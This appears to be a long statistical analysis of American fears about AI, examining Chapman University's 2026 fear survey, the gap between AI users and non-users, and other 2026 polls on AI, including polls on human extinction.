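AI harming personal relationships was also among the 25 most common fears. Respondents might have been thinking of a teenager who confides in a chatbot instead of friends, a husband who prefers a chatbot to his wife, or a faked intimate picture that ends a relationship. The question did not specify whose relationships AI would harm, so people could have feared for other people's relationships but not their own.

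Young people's use of chatbots gives the fear some basis. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't.

The study can't show that chatbots made users lonely. Someone with few friends has more reason to talk to a chatbot, so the loneliness may have come first. Both may be true, if lonely people turn to AI and then make less effort to meet anyone. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a group of regular users to give up their AI companions for a few months, then comparing how lonely the two halves felt.

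About 93% of the young people in the Gallup study had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI as a companion have not entirely replaced human friends with it. A yes-or-no measure of friendship would not detect smaller losses, such as seeing the same friends less often or telling them less. The study also covers little about couples and families, where American adults who fear for relationships might expect the harm.

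According to Pew Research Center, American adults under 30 largely think AI will make human connection harder to find, although most of them say they use chatbots.

### Hopes and worries about new technologies

Of the new technologies Chapman asked about, clean energy and life-extending medicine drew more hope than worry. The reverse was true of genetically engineered babies, romance with AI and employee monitoring, which Ayhan described as constant monitoring.

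A simple explanation is that people welcome technologies with an obvious benefit and dislike those that give someone else power over them. Employee monitoring fits this well, since employers impose it on workers. It also resembles government tracking of personal data, which ranked eighth among fears in the same survey. Genetic engineering fits too, because parents would make a permanent choice for a child who could not agree to it.

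Romance with AI does not fit this pattern because it is voluntary. Respondents who worried about it were probably thinking less about themselves than about lonely people they knew, their children, or a society in which fewer people form couples. Some may have found the idea distasteful, which a question about hope and worry can't distinguish from fear of actual harm.

The hopeful answers may not reflect support for AI. Madata.GR describes the medical and energy advances as applications of AI, but Marketplace presents them as examples of technology in general. A new cancer drug or a better solar panel may be developed with little use of AI. Someone could welcome clean energy and still fear AI's effect on the environment, perhaps because data centres would use much of the new supply.

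People do see medical promise in AI when asked about it directly. In the Anthropic survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses for AI, according to Coinlive. Since 64% of the same sample named job loss as a top fear, at least 12% must have given both answers.

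## Whether fear of AI rose or the questions changed

Chapman's figures show no rise in fear of AI in 2026. Chapman had never before asked about the two AI fears in the top ten, so they have no earlier scores for comparison. The only AI fear known to be on both the 2025 and 2026 questionnaires scored lower in 2026. When Chapman published the results, however, the host of Marketplace asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks" of American fears, and David Brancaccio agreed that it was. The Turkish article by Ayhan also mentions a rise in fears about AI.

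The new questions and a drop in other fears could have put AI in the top ten even if fear of AI had not grown, and the effect of each can be estimated. Fear of AI may still have grown without the survey recording it.

### The falling cut-off

The cutoff for the top ten fears fell from 52.7% in 2025 to 47.3% in 2026. The table shows where each of the two AI items would have ranked in earlier waves if its 2026 score alone had been added to that year's list.

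| Wave | Top-ten cut-off | Place of 51.9% (AI and politics) | Place of 49.7% (AI and the economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.7% | 14th to 17th | 19th or lower |
| 2020/21 | 49.3% | In the top ten | In the top ten |
| 2022 | 51.5% | 10th | 11th or 12th |
| 2023 | 48.0% | In the top ten | 8th or higher |
| 2024 | 52.5% | 14th | 16th |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 13th | 17th |
| 2026 | 47.3% | 3rd | 7th |

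The 2022 and 2024 rows use Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), and the 2025 row uses the university's 2025 list. Some ranks are given as ranges because only part of that year's ranking is available.

A fear at 51.9% would have ranked second in 2015, when cyberterrorism took that place with 44.8%, but it could have ranked third or 14th in other years.

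In 2025, 49.2% of respondents feared AI replacing people in the workforce, and that fear ranked 17th. The same percentage would have ranked eighth in 2026, so AI could have made the 2026 top ten without any new questions or any increase in fear.

In 2026, as Marketplace reported, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or not having enough money for the future, but only because the latter two fears had dropped. In 2025, cyberterrorism stood at 55.9% and not having enough money for the future at 52.4%. At those levels, both would have ranked above AI harming the political process.

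The new items also make the fall in the top-ten cut-off look smaller, because they take two of the ten places. Without them, the fears ranked 11th and 12th would have moved into the top ten, and the cut-off would have been the 12th fear's score, which was at most 47.3%. That is at least 5.4 points below the previous year's cut-off.

### How two declining fears entered the top ten

Fear of a terrorist attack rose from 15th place in 2025 to tenth in 2026, even though the share of respondents who were afraid fell from 49.9% to 47.3%. Of the 14 fears that ranked above it in 2025, seven had dropped below it or left the questionnaire by 2026: cyberterrorism, two kinds of water pollution, Russia using nuclear weapons, not having enough money for the future, corporate tracking and identity theft. The two AI items came in above it, leaving nine fears ahead of it.

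Biological warfare rose from 12th to ninth in the same way, although its share fell from 52.3% to 48.2%. Five of the eleven fears that had been above it no longer ranked above it, and the two AI items now did, making eight in total.

Bader's comment about greater fear of biological warfare and terrorism therefore fits their ranks but not their percentages. Both percentages fell by less than the margin of error, so it is fair to say these two fears held roughly steady while others fell.

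Fear of corrupt officials stayed in first place even though its share fell by 8.0 points, because it had begun with a long lead.

### The one AI item with a history

Marketplace gave an approximate rank for the fear of AI replacing humans at work in 2026, but not the percentage of respondents who reported it. That percentage was at most 47.3%, which is at least 1.9 points below the 2025 figure. The margin of error on a difference between the two waves is about 5 points, so the 2026 figure would have to be about 44% or lower for the fall to be clearly more than sampling error.

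Fear of AI replacing people at work probably fell. Brancaccio was apparently reading down the list, and he mentioned this fear after AI hurting the environment, which came just below 18th. That suggests it ranked between 20th and 25th. In 2024 and 2025, the fears in those places were 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points below the tenth-ranked fear. If the gap was similar in 2026, about 40% to 43% of respondents were afraid of AI replacing people at work, a fall of 6 to 9 points. This estimate could be too low if the percentages in the middle of the 2026 list were unusually close together.

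The drop in rank from 17th is less informative, because new AI items account for much of it. Fears of AI harming politics, the economy and the environment all seem to have ranked above fear of AI replacing workers. Adding three fears above the job item in the 2025 list would have moved it to 20th even if no one's answers had changed. Among the fears Chapman had asked about before, the job item probably slipped by a few places at most. Fear of AI replacing workers seems to have declined roughly in line with other leading fears.

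The new questions may also have lowered the job item's score. In 2025 the job item was the only question about AI, so someone who feared AI mainly for what it might do to elections could have ticked "afraid" there because it was the closest option. In 2026 the same person could report that fear directly, and might then have answered the job question only with work in mind. People also tend to judge an item against the items around it, so losing some jobs may have seemed less frightening beside damage to the whole economy.

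Neither effect would mean people had become calmer about AI. The published percentages can't show how large the effects were, because the percentages also reflect every other difference between April 2025 and April 2026.

### Why so many leading fears fell

The eight leading fears of 2026 that Chapman had also asked about in 2025 fell by an average of 4.4 points, including fear of a world war, which rose. This average probably understates the decline in the leading fears of 2025, because the ones that fell furthest, such as cyberterrorism, are no longer in the top ten. Fear of not having enough money for the future also dropped out of the top ten, falling by at least 5.1 points.

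In October 2024 Bader told The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, that fear overall "is increasing dramatically". His evidence was the growing number of fears shared by a majority of respondents. Fifteen fears scored above 50% in 2024, compared with only a few in the survey's early years. By that measure the trend then reversed, with 14 fears above 50% in 2025 and six in 2026, one of which was new.

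Earlier waves of the survey provide some evidence about whether fear rose or the questions changed. The figures below come from Chapman University's comparison of 2020/21 with 2022 and from its *Chapman Survey of American Fears, Waves 9 and 10 Compared* (2024).

| Share afraid | 2020/21 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological warfare | 49.3% | 51.5% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| Air pollution | 41.3% | 47.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
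| Becoming seriously ill | 38.3% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| Break-ins | 31.0% | 35.9% | 30.4% | 36.4% |
| Abduction or kidnapping | 25.5% | 30.2% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

All five fears rose in 2022, fell in 2023 and rose again in 2024. It is hard to think of an event that would make fears of smog, burglars, kidnappers and personal illness rise and fall together like this. More likely, people report more fear of everything in some waves of the survey than in others. The 2026 wave looks like another low one, at least for the fears near the top of the list.

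Part of the increase could be due to who happened to be in the sample. The same people rate every item, so a sample with slightly more people who readily call themselves afraid will score higher on nearly all of them. SSRS weights respondents by traits such as age, party and religion, but not by how anxious they are.

This also means that eight changes from one pair of waves are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that the answers to any two of the items had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The margin of error on the average change would then be about

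5.0 × √((1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8) = 3.8 points.

The average fall of 4.4 points is slightly larger than that margin. If the correlation were stronger, the margin would approach 5 points, and the whole fall could be due to chance.

A change of method could also shift the results of an entire wave, but the last known change had little effect. Between the 2024 and 2025 waves, SSRS changed how it selected panel members. Chapman University's comparison of those waves includes 59 fears with comparable percentages, excluding three money items that offered a "doesn't apply to me" answer in 2025. Those 59 rose by an average of 0.7 points, with 38 going up and 21 going down. The larger sample in 2026 should have made the results more precise without raising or lowering them.

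Changes to the list of fears are an even weaker explanation. Adding or removing fears changes the ranks directly, but it changes the percentages only if people answer a question differently because of the questions around it. That is plausible for AI and jobs, but much less plausible for corrupt officials. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) lists corrupt officials in a separate group with government drones and restrictions on firearms. A few questions about AI elsewhere in the survey are very unlikely to have lowered the percentage for corrupt officials by eight points.

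The remaining possibility is that Americans really were less afraid in April 2026. They had little reason to be, since the country had recently been at war with Iran and a growing majority thought corruption was widespread, but people can tire of being afraid or come to expect bad news. However, Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac said in the statement Tangermann quoted that many fears had risen. If so, the 2026 sample can't simply have been less fearful about everything.

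Chapman could use fears unrelated to the news to tell a change in the sample from a change in mood. Fear of heights was 34.7% in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, and fear of sharks was 34.6% and 35.2%. If both dropped by four or five points in 2026, the sample would be the most likely cause, because people had no new reason to fear heights or sharks less. If both stayed near 35% while fears about government, money and illness fell, a change in mood would be more likely.

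### The case that the fear was already there

The argument from the cut-off would be weaker if fear scores were generally low in 2026. Placing 2026 scores in the 2025 list assumes that people would have rated the AI items the same a year earlier. But if respondents rated most of the leading fears higher in 2025, they might have rated the AI items higher too. Adding the average difference of 4.4 points to the 2026 scores would give 56.3% for AI harming the political process and 54.1% for AI hurting the economy, which would have ranked fourth and eighth in 2025.

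On this view, both fears might have been in the top ten a year earlier if Chapman had asked about them. The first AI entries in 2026 would then reflect a gap in the earlier questionnaires. Nobody knows whether fear of AI would have followed the other fears, since fear of a world war did not. Still, a lower cut-off does not weaken the AI results relative to the other fears of 2026, because the same people rated AI and the illness of a loved one in the same survey, and about as many were afraid of each.

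New items on topical subjects often start near the top, because researchers tend to add questions about things people are already worried about. In 2017 the Republican plan to replace President Obama's health care law ranked second the first time Chapman listed it. That was not evidence that fear of the plan had grown, since the plan was new. It is not on the 2024 or 2025 list.

New items don't always rank high. Three items in the 2025 survey were not on the 2024 list: becoming disabled, which ranked 32nd, homeless tent encampments, 63rd, and homeless people, last at 67th. So novelty alone can't explain the high scores for AI and politics and for AI and the economy. Respondents also distinguished between the AI items, placing harm to personal relationships well below harm to the political process.

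The number of questions also matters. Chapman asked one question about AI in 2025 and at least five in 2026. Splitting a subject into several specific harms makes it more likely that one will score highly, even if overall fear stays the same. If Chapman had asked separately about AI-made fakes, chatbots that mislead voters and political spending by AI companies, several more items might have ranked near the top, or none of the three might have frightened half the country.

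Much of the growth in fear seems to have happened before 2026. The largest jump in Chapman's series was between 2022, when 27.6% feared computers replacing workers, and 2024, when 46.8% feared AI doing so. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with the share more concerned than excited about AI rising from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and staying between 50% and 52% since. Chapman's new questions may therefore have measured in 2026 a fear that had already been widespread for two or three years.

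### What repeating the questions in 2027 would settle

If Chapman asks the same AI questions in 2027, with the same answer choices and in the same part of the questionnaire, each question will have its first year-on-year comparison. With samples of about 1,200, a change of roughly 5 points would be needed to rule out sampling error. Fear of AI harming the political process would have to rise to about 57% or fall to about 47% before we could be confident it had changed. A change in its rank, even from third to first or out of the top ten, would not be enough by itself.

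Chapman could make the comparison fairer by allowing for high and low waves. It could take the change in an AI item and subtract the average change in all the other repeated items:

excess change = change in the AI item − average change in the other items.

Between 2024 and 2025, the job-replacement item rose 2.4 points and the 59 comparable fears rose 0.7 on average, an excess of 1.7 points for the job item. This calculation uses the job item's 2024 score, which Chapman's comparison table left out. If an AI item fell 2 points in a year when other fears fell 5 on average, its excess would be 3, and it would be reasonable to say that fear of AI had risen relative to other fears. Subtracting the average change also removes some of the error from an unusually anxious or calm sample.

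Respondents answered the 2026 survey in April, seven months before the midterm elections. On the political item, fear of AI could drop in 2027 simply because there is no national election that year and people are thinking less about campaigns. The economic item should depend less on the election calendar, so it would probably be the better guide to whether fear of AI is growing. A third survey in 2028 would help separate the effect of elections from a longer trend.

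Repeating the 2026 questions exactly in later surveys would not show how fear changed before April 2026. If the political item rose to 60% in 2027, that would show a rise from 2026, but not how fear changed in the year before the 2026 survey.

Chapman could, however, measure how the new AI questions affect answers to the old one. It would give a random half of the sample all the AI items and the other half only the job-replacement item, in its 2025 position among the other technology fears. Chapman used this kind of design in 2025, when it asked half its respondents whether violence against the government was sometimes acceptable and the other half whether they would damage property for a political cause. With about 600 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 points, so a single wave would detect only a large effect. If 49% reported fear of job replacement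 when it was the only AI item and 41% did when it appeared with the others, the added questions could explain most of the item's apparent fall in 2026.

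## Why people who use AI report less fear of it

In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it. カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the researchers could not tell whether using AI had made people less afraid. According to the same article, Chapman economist Seth Benzell predicts that fear of AI may fade with time because the number of users is growing quickly.

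### How solid the nine-point gap is

カラパイア and Madata.GR give the split only for the political item. David Brancaccio said more broadly on Marketplace that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but gave no figures. None of these reports gives the size of each group, so any margin of error for the gap is a rough estimate.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) offers a starting point. In its poll of 1,090 US adults in November 2025, 37% used AI at least weekly in their personal lives and 38% never did. In Chapman's sample of 1,221, those shares would mean about 452 weekly users and 464 people who never used AI. The margin of error on the difference between them is

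1.96 × √(*D* × (0.46 × 0.54 / 452 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 464)),

where *D* is the design effect from weighting. The values from earlier waves, 1.35 to 1.73, give a margin of 7.5 to 8.5 points. Nine points is just outside that.

But AI use was still growing, and a smaller group of people who never use it would widen the margin. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University report, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the previous week. The table shows three possible splits. Its last column shows how many occasional users must have been afraid for the whole sample to reach 51.9%.

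| Weekly users | Never use AI | Margin on the gap | Occasional users afraid (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 7.5 to 8.5 points | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 7.9 to 9.0 points | 61% |
| 65% | 20% | 8.3 to 9.4 points | 73% |

The gap is probably real, but it is barely large enough to support that conclusion. The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that occasional users are far more afraid than anyone else. Fewer people may have counted as weekly users under Chapman's question than under Elon's.

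The last column also suggests that fear doesn't decline steadily with use. If more than about a third of respondents used AI weekly, occasional users must have been more afraid than people who never used it. Rounding in the published percentages could put that threshold between 29% and 40%, so the safer conclusion is that occasional users were probably no less afraid than people who never used AI.

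### What could explain it

Using AI may make people less afraid of it. Someone who has seen a chatbot make simple mistakes, such as getting a train timetable wrong, may find it hard to imagine the same software bringing down a democracy. But using AI for recipes and emails teaches people very little about faked videos or political donations, so it would reduce their fear of AI in politics only if a general feeling of ease carried over.

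Using AI can also give people new worries. In the Elon survey, 39% of language model users said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated, although most were generally positive about their own use. If familiarity gradually reduced fear, occasional users should fall between the other two groups, but they probably didn't. Perhaps only regular use makes a difference. When Gallup tested its own questions about AI, people who used AI once a day felt quite differently about it from people who used it many times a day, so the "at least weekly" group may combine very different users.

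Fear may instead keep people away from AI. Someone who thinks AI companies are corrupting politics, for example, has a good reason not to use their products. In that case, the share of people who are afraid could rise among both users and non-users as AI spreads, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 people use AI, and 16 of the users (40%) and 36 of the 60 non-users (60%) are afraid. Then 20 of the non-users start using AI, and because the less fearful ones go first, only ten of the 20 are afraid. Now 26 of the 60 users (43%) and 26 of the 40 non-users (65%) are afraid, but the total is still 52.

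AI use and fear of AI may also have no effect on each other, with some other trait influencing both. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that women, older adults, people with less education and people who go online less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Income could also influence both use and fear. Gizmodo, reporting on a 2026 Pew poll, says that Americans with the highest incomes were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and people with savings may be less afraid in general.

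Age is a less convincing explanation in the United States. According to Gizmodo, people over 50 were the least likely to expect AI to harm society, at 37%. Young adults use chatbots more and have become more hostile to AI, so on general questions age would tend to make the gap between users and non-users look smaller. Questions about elections may be an exception, since older people in the Carnegie survey worried more about AI's effect on elections. Party could help explain the gap only if Republicans, whom YouGov found less worried about AI, also used it more.

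The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Comparing people with similar traits | Following the same people | Giving AI to a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reduces fear | Gap remains | Fear falls after people start | That half becomes less afraid |
| Fearful people avoid AI | Gap remains | Less fearful people start first | No change |
| Another trait affects both | Gap shrinks or disappears | No change after people start | No change |

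More than one explanation could be true. Brancaccio suggested two of them on Marketplace, that familiarity breeds trust or that "techies are by nature techno-optimists". He said the data did not show which was right.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Chapman could make the first comparison with the answers it already has. It could also check fears unrelated to AI, such as sharks and heights. If weekly users were nine points less afraid of those as well, the gap would more likely come from the kind of people who use AI than from anything about AI itself.

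Outside researchers will eventually be able to try this, because Chapman University releases its full data through the online Association of Religion Data Archives. The release can take a while; the suggested citation for the 2022 data is dated September 2024.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down Americans' answers to two surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July, by how much they use AI. Results like these can show whether a gap between heavier and lighter users persists, but to find out whether AI use or lower fear came first, researchers need to know when particular people started using AI and how afraid they were beforehand.

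Chapman could find out why by having SSRS invite the 2026 respondents back in 2027 and ask about their AI use and fear. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC. A similar fall among Chapman's 1,221 respondents would produce about 160 new users, if everyone came back. With that many new users, the survey could detect only a large change in fear.

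An experiment would give a clearer answer than a survey. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and introduced a random half to ChatGPT. Concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily in that half. Two weeks later, people in that half were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT at work.

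The experiment's result counts against the idea that trying AI is enough to make people less afraid of it. Months of regular use could still reduce fear, and ChatGPT was still new to many people at the time. The experiment also tested a work tool, and fear about politics may respond differently.

The much larger British study of persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues could have tested this by adding a question about fear of AI at the end. The answers would have shown whether talking with a chatbot changed people's fear as well as their political opinions, although a chatbot that tries to change people's politics is hardly typical.

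### Testing Benzell's forecast

If Benzell is right and use accounts for the whole nine-point gap, fear would fall by nine points among people who became weekly users. If another 20% of Americans did so, the national figure would fall by only 1.8 points (0.20 × 9), which Chapman's survey would probably not detect. If all Americans used AI weekly, 46% would still be afraid of its effect on politics, which is 5.9 points below the 2026 figure and just under that year's top-ten cut-off.

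Use can grow that fast. In the Elon survey, weekly use was 65%, up from 52% in early 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In Japan, the share of people who had ever used generative AI rose from 26.7% to 58.8% in a single year, according to government figures that カラパイア cites. Even a 32-point jump like Japan's would lower the share of people who are afraid by only about 3 points if each new user became nine points less likely to be afraid.

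The forecast is therefore difficult to test with national totals. American concern about AI has not fallen as use has grown, but even a small increase in everyone's fear would cancel out the effect Benzell expects.

Some attitudes have moved in the opposite direction from the forecast, and by much more than that. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while more people described themselves as knowledgeable about it. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 36% to 47%. If using AI does calm people, other influences have more than offset that effect.

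Fear of AI replacing workers probably fell between 2025 and 2026, but growth in AI use could account for only one or two percentage points of the drop.

Hope and worry can also grow together. The share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the AI Index. The share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the same people are often both excited and nervous.

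### The "worried West"

Between April and July 2026, Gallup polled about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for a study commissioned by Microsoft. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the countries. The other three were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

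*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's own account of the study, describes high levels of worry across Western countries. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing ones (*AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, The Star, 2026).

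Within countries, the study found much the same relationship as Chapman did. Diego-Rosell described a "very strong relationship" between frequent use, greater trust and lower worry, but said that Gallup did not know which caused which. In the United States, 68% of daily users still said they were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), a French news report. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even the heaviest users wanted more regulation.

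It may seem that if users are less afraid, countries with more users should be less afraid too. This doesn't follow, as two invented countries show:

| | Share who use AI | Users afraid | Non-users afraid | Everyone afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| Country B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 37% |

In both countries, users are ten percentage points less likely to be afraid than non-users. Yet Country A has more than twice as many users and its people are much more fearful overall, because something other than use makes everyone there more afraid. Comparing only the overall figures for the two countries would suggest that using AI makes people afraid. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole groups is called the ecological fallacy.

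The table can also describe one country at two dates. If Country B is the United States some years ago and Country A is the United States now, use and fear have both risen, even though users were less afraid than non-users at both dates. The same arithmetic applies to the real changes in the United States, which have been much smaller.

The reasons some countries are more afraid are less clear. Wealth can't fully explain the difference, because Singapore is rich and Begeek lists it with China among the far more optimistic countries. Worry also isn't confined to the West as most people would define it. Pew Research Center found that roughly half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited, about the same as in the United States and Italy. Gault says that positive feelings generally rose with adoption across the 37 countries, so the worried Western countries are exceptions.

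Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress or worry may express some of it when asked about AI. That might help explain the worry in Egypt and Palestine, although Gallup's data can't show how much of it is specific to AI. For the United States, Gault points to the news, where Americans had spent months hearing people inside AI companies warn that the technology could end all life on Earth. People hear those warnings whether or not they use a chatbot.

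## What other American polls found in 2026

In March 2026, a month before Chapman's survey, 80% of American adults told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI. Only about half of Chapman's respondents were afraid of either of the AI harms in its top ten. Most of that gap comes from how the two polls asked their questions.

Questions that pollsters have repeated are a better guide to whether opinion changed. The answers show that Americans became more likely to expect harm from AI between 2025 and 2026, but that opinion changed little between the spring and autumn of 2026.

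### Polls before and during Chapman's survey

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought its speed was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make that information more secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026).

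NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse.

From 19 to 23 March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults by phone, "How concerned are you about AI?" Of those adults, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. In a separate question, 35% were very or somewhat excited. Since 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, at least 15% were both.

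Quinnipiac also repeated a question from April 2025 about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase may have come from people who had no opinion a year earlier.

Quinnipiac's two polls are some of the best outside evidence that Americans turned against AI between Chapman's 2025 and 2026 waves, because they took place at almost the same times as those waves. The 11-point rise is also too large to be sampling error. But Quinnipiac asked about expected harm in daily life, so its polls can't show whether more people were afraid of what AI would do to politics or the economy.

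YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April. Of these, 46% thought AI's effects on society would be negative and 31% thought they would be positive.

Fox News (2026) polled voters from 17 to 20 April, the same month as Chapman's survey. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 42% thought AI hurt the national economy and 27% thought it helped. Chapman's 49.7% is higher, perhaps because people can fear damage they don't think AI has done yet. Chapman also surveyed all adults, not just voters.

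### Pew's question since 2021

Pew has the longest series on Americans' general feelings about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest wave, it surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the date of each wave, and Pew Research Center breaks the results down by age:

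| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. The mainly concerned group grew by 14 points over the next eight months. Most of the people who joined it had probably felt equally concerned and excited before, because that group shrank by ten points and the mainly excited group by five.

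Chapman's job-replacement item rose between 2022 and 2024, when its wording changed from "computers" to "AI". Pew asked about AI both before and after the jump in its own results, so a switch to the word "AI" can't have caused that jump. It seems likely that at least part of Chapman's rise was also a real change in opinion.

The national figures have been flat since 2023, but opinion has changed considerably within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The share of the older group who were mainly excited rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the change was towards mixed feelings. Adults under 30 had been the least concerned age group in every earlier wave, but in 2026 they were more concerned than every group except people over 65.

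### Other summer polls

On 18 and 19 June, Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 61% agreed, including 21% who agreed strongly. Forty-eight percent agreed that they were excited about the possibilities AI brought to their lives.

Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August and found that half said they were worried about AI. The share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. The respondents were not a random sample, so these figures are less reliable than Pew's.

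Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters in a July HarrisX poll had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one. In the NBC poll, 26% had a favourable view and 46% a negative one. More people had neither view in the NBC poll (28%, compared with 8% in the HarrisX poll), but that doesn't explain the difference. Among people who took a side, 61% were favourable in the HarrisX poll and 36% in NBC's.

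HarrisX also asked respondents about AI saving time on repetitive tasks and starting a new industrial revolution. If those questions came first, they could have made people feel more positive about AI. Without knowing the order, it is hard to say more than that the HarrisX result differs from the others.

Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

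In 2026, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. That share was up eight points from 2025, but it had been 40% in 2023.

In the Rutgers survey, 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. But over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so some people may have been judging the government that would oversee AI.

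### Polls on human survival

None of the five AI items that Marketplace named from Chapman's survey was about AI destroying humanity. Several other polls included questions about this, and their results look very inconsistent.

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

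*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll that asked more than 2,000 adults in September how great a chance there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds thought the chance was at least "moderate", including 17% who were "almost certain", while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The share answering at least "moderate" was 70% among Kamala Harris voters and 60% among Trump voters. The headline goes further than the poll, which measured how likely people thought the danger was, not how frightened they were.

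CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

The polls asked different questions, so these results do not show that belief in extinction rose from 27% to 73% in four months. Someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at one in ten could reasonably tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, tell Politico that there was a moderate chance, and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. An unlikely event can still be very concerning if it would do enough harm, which is why many people insure their houses against fire.

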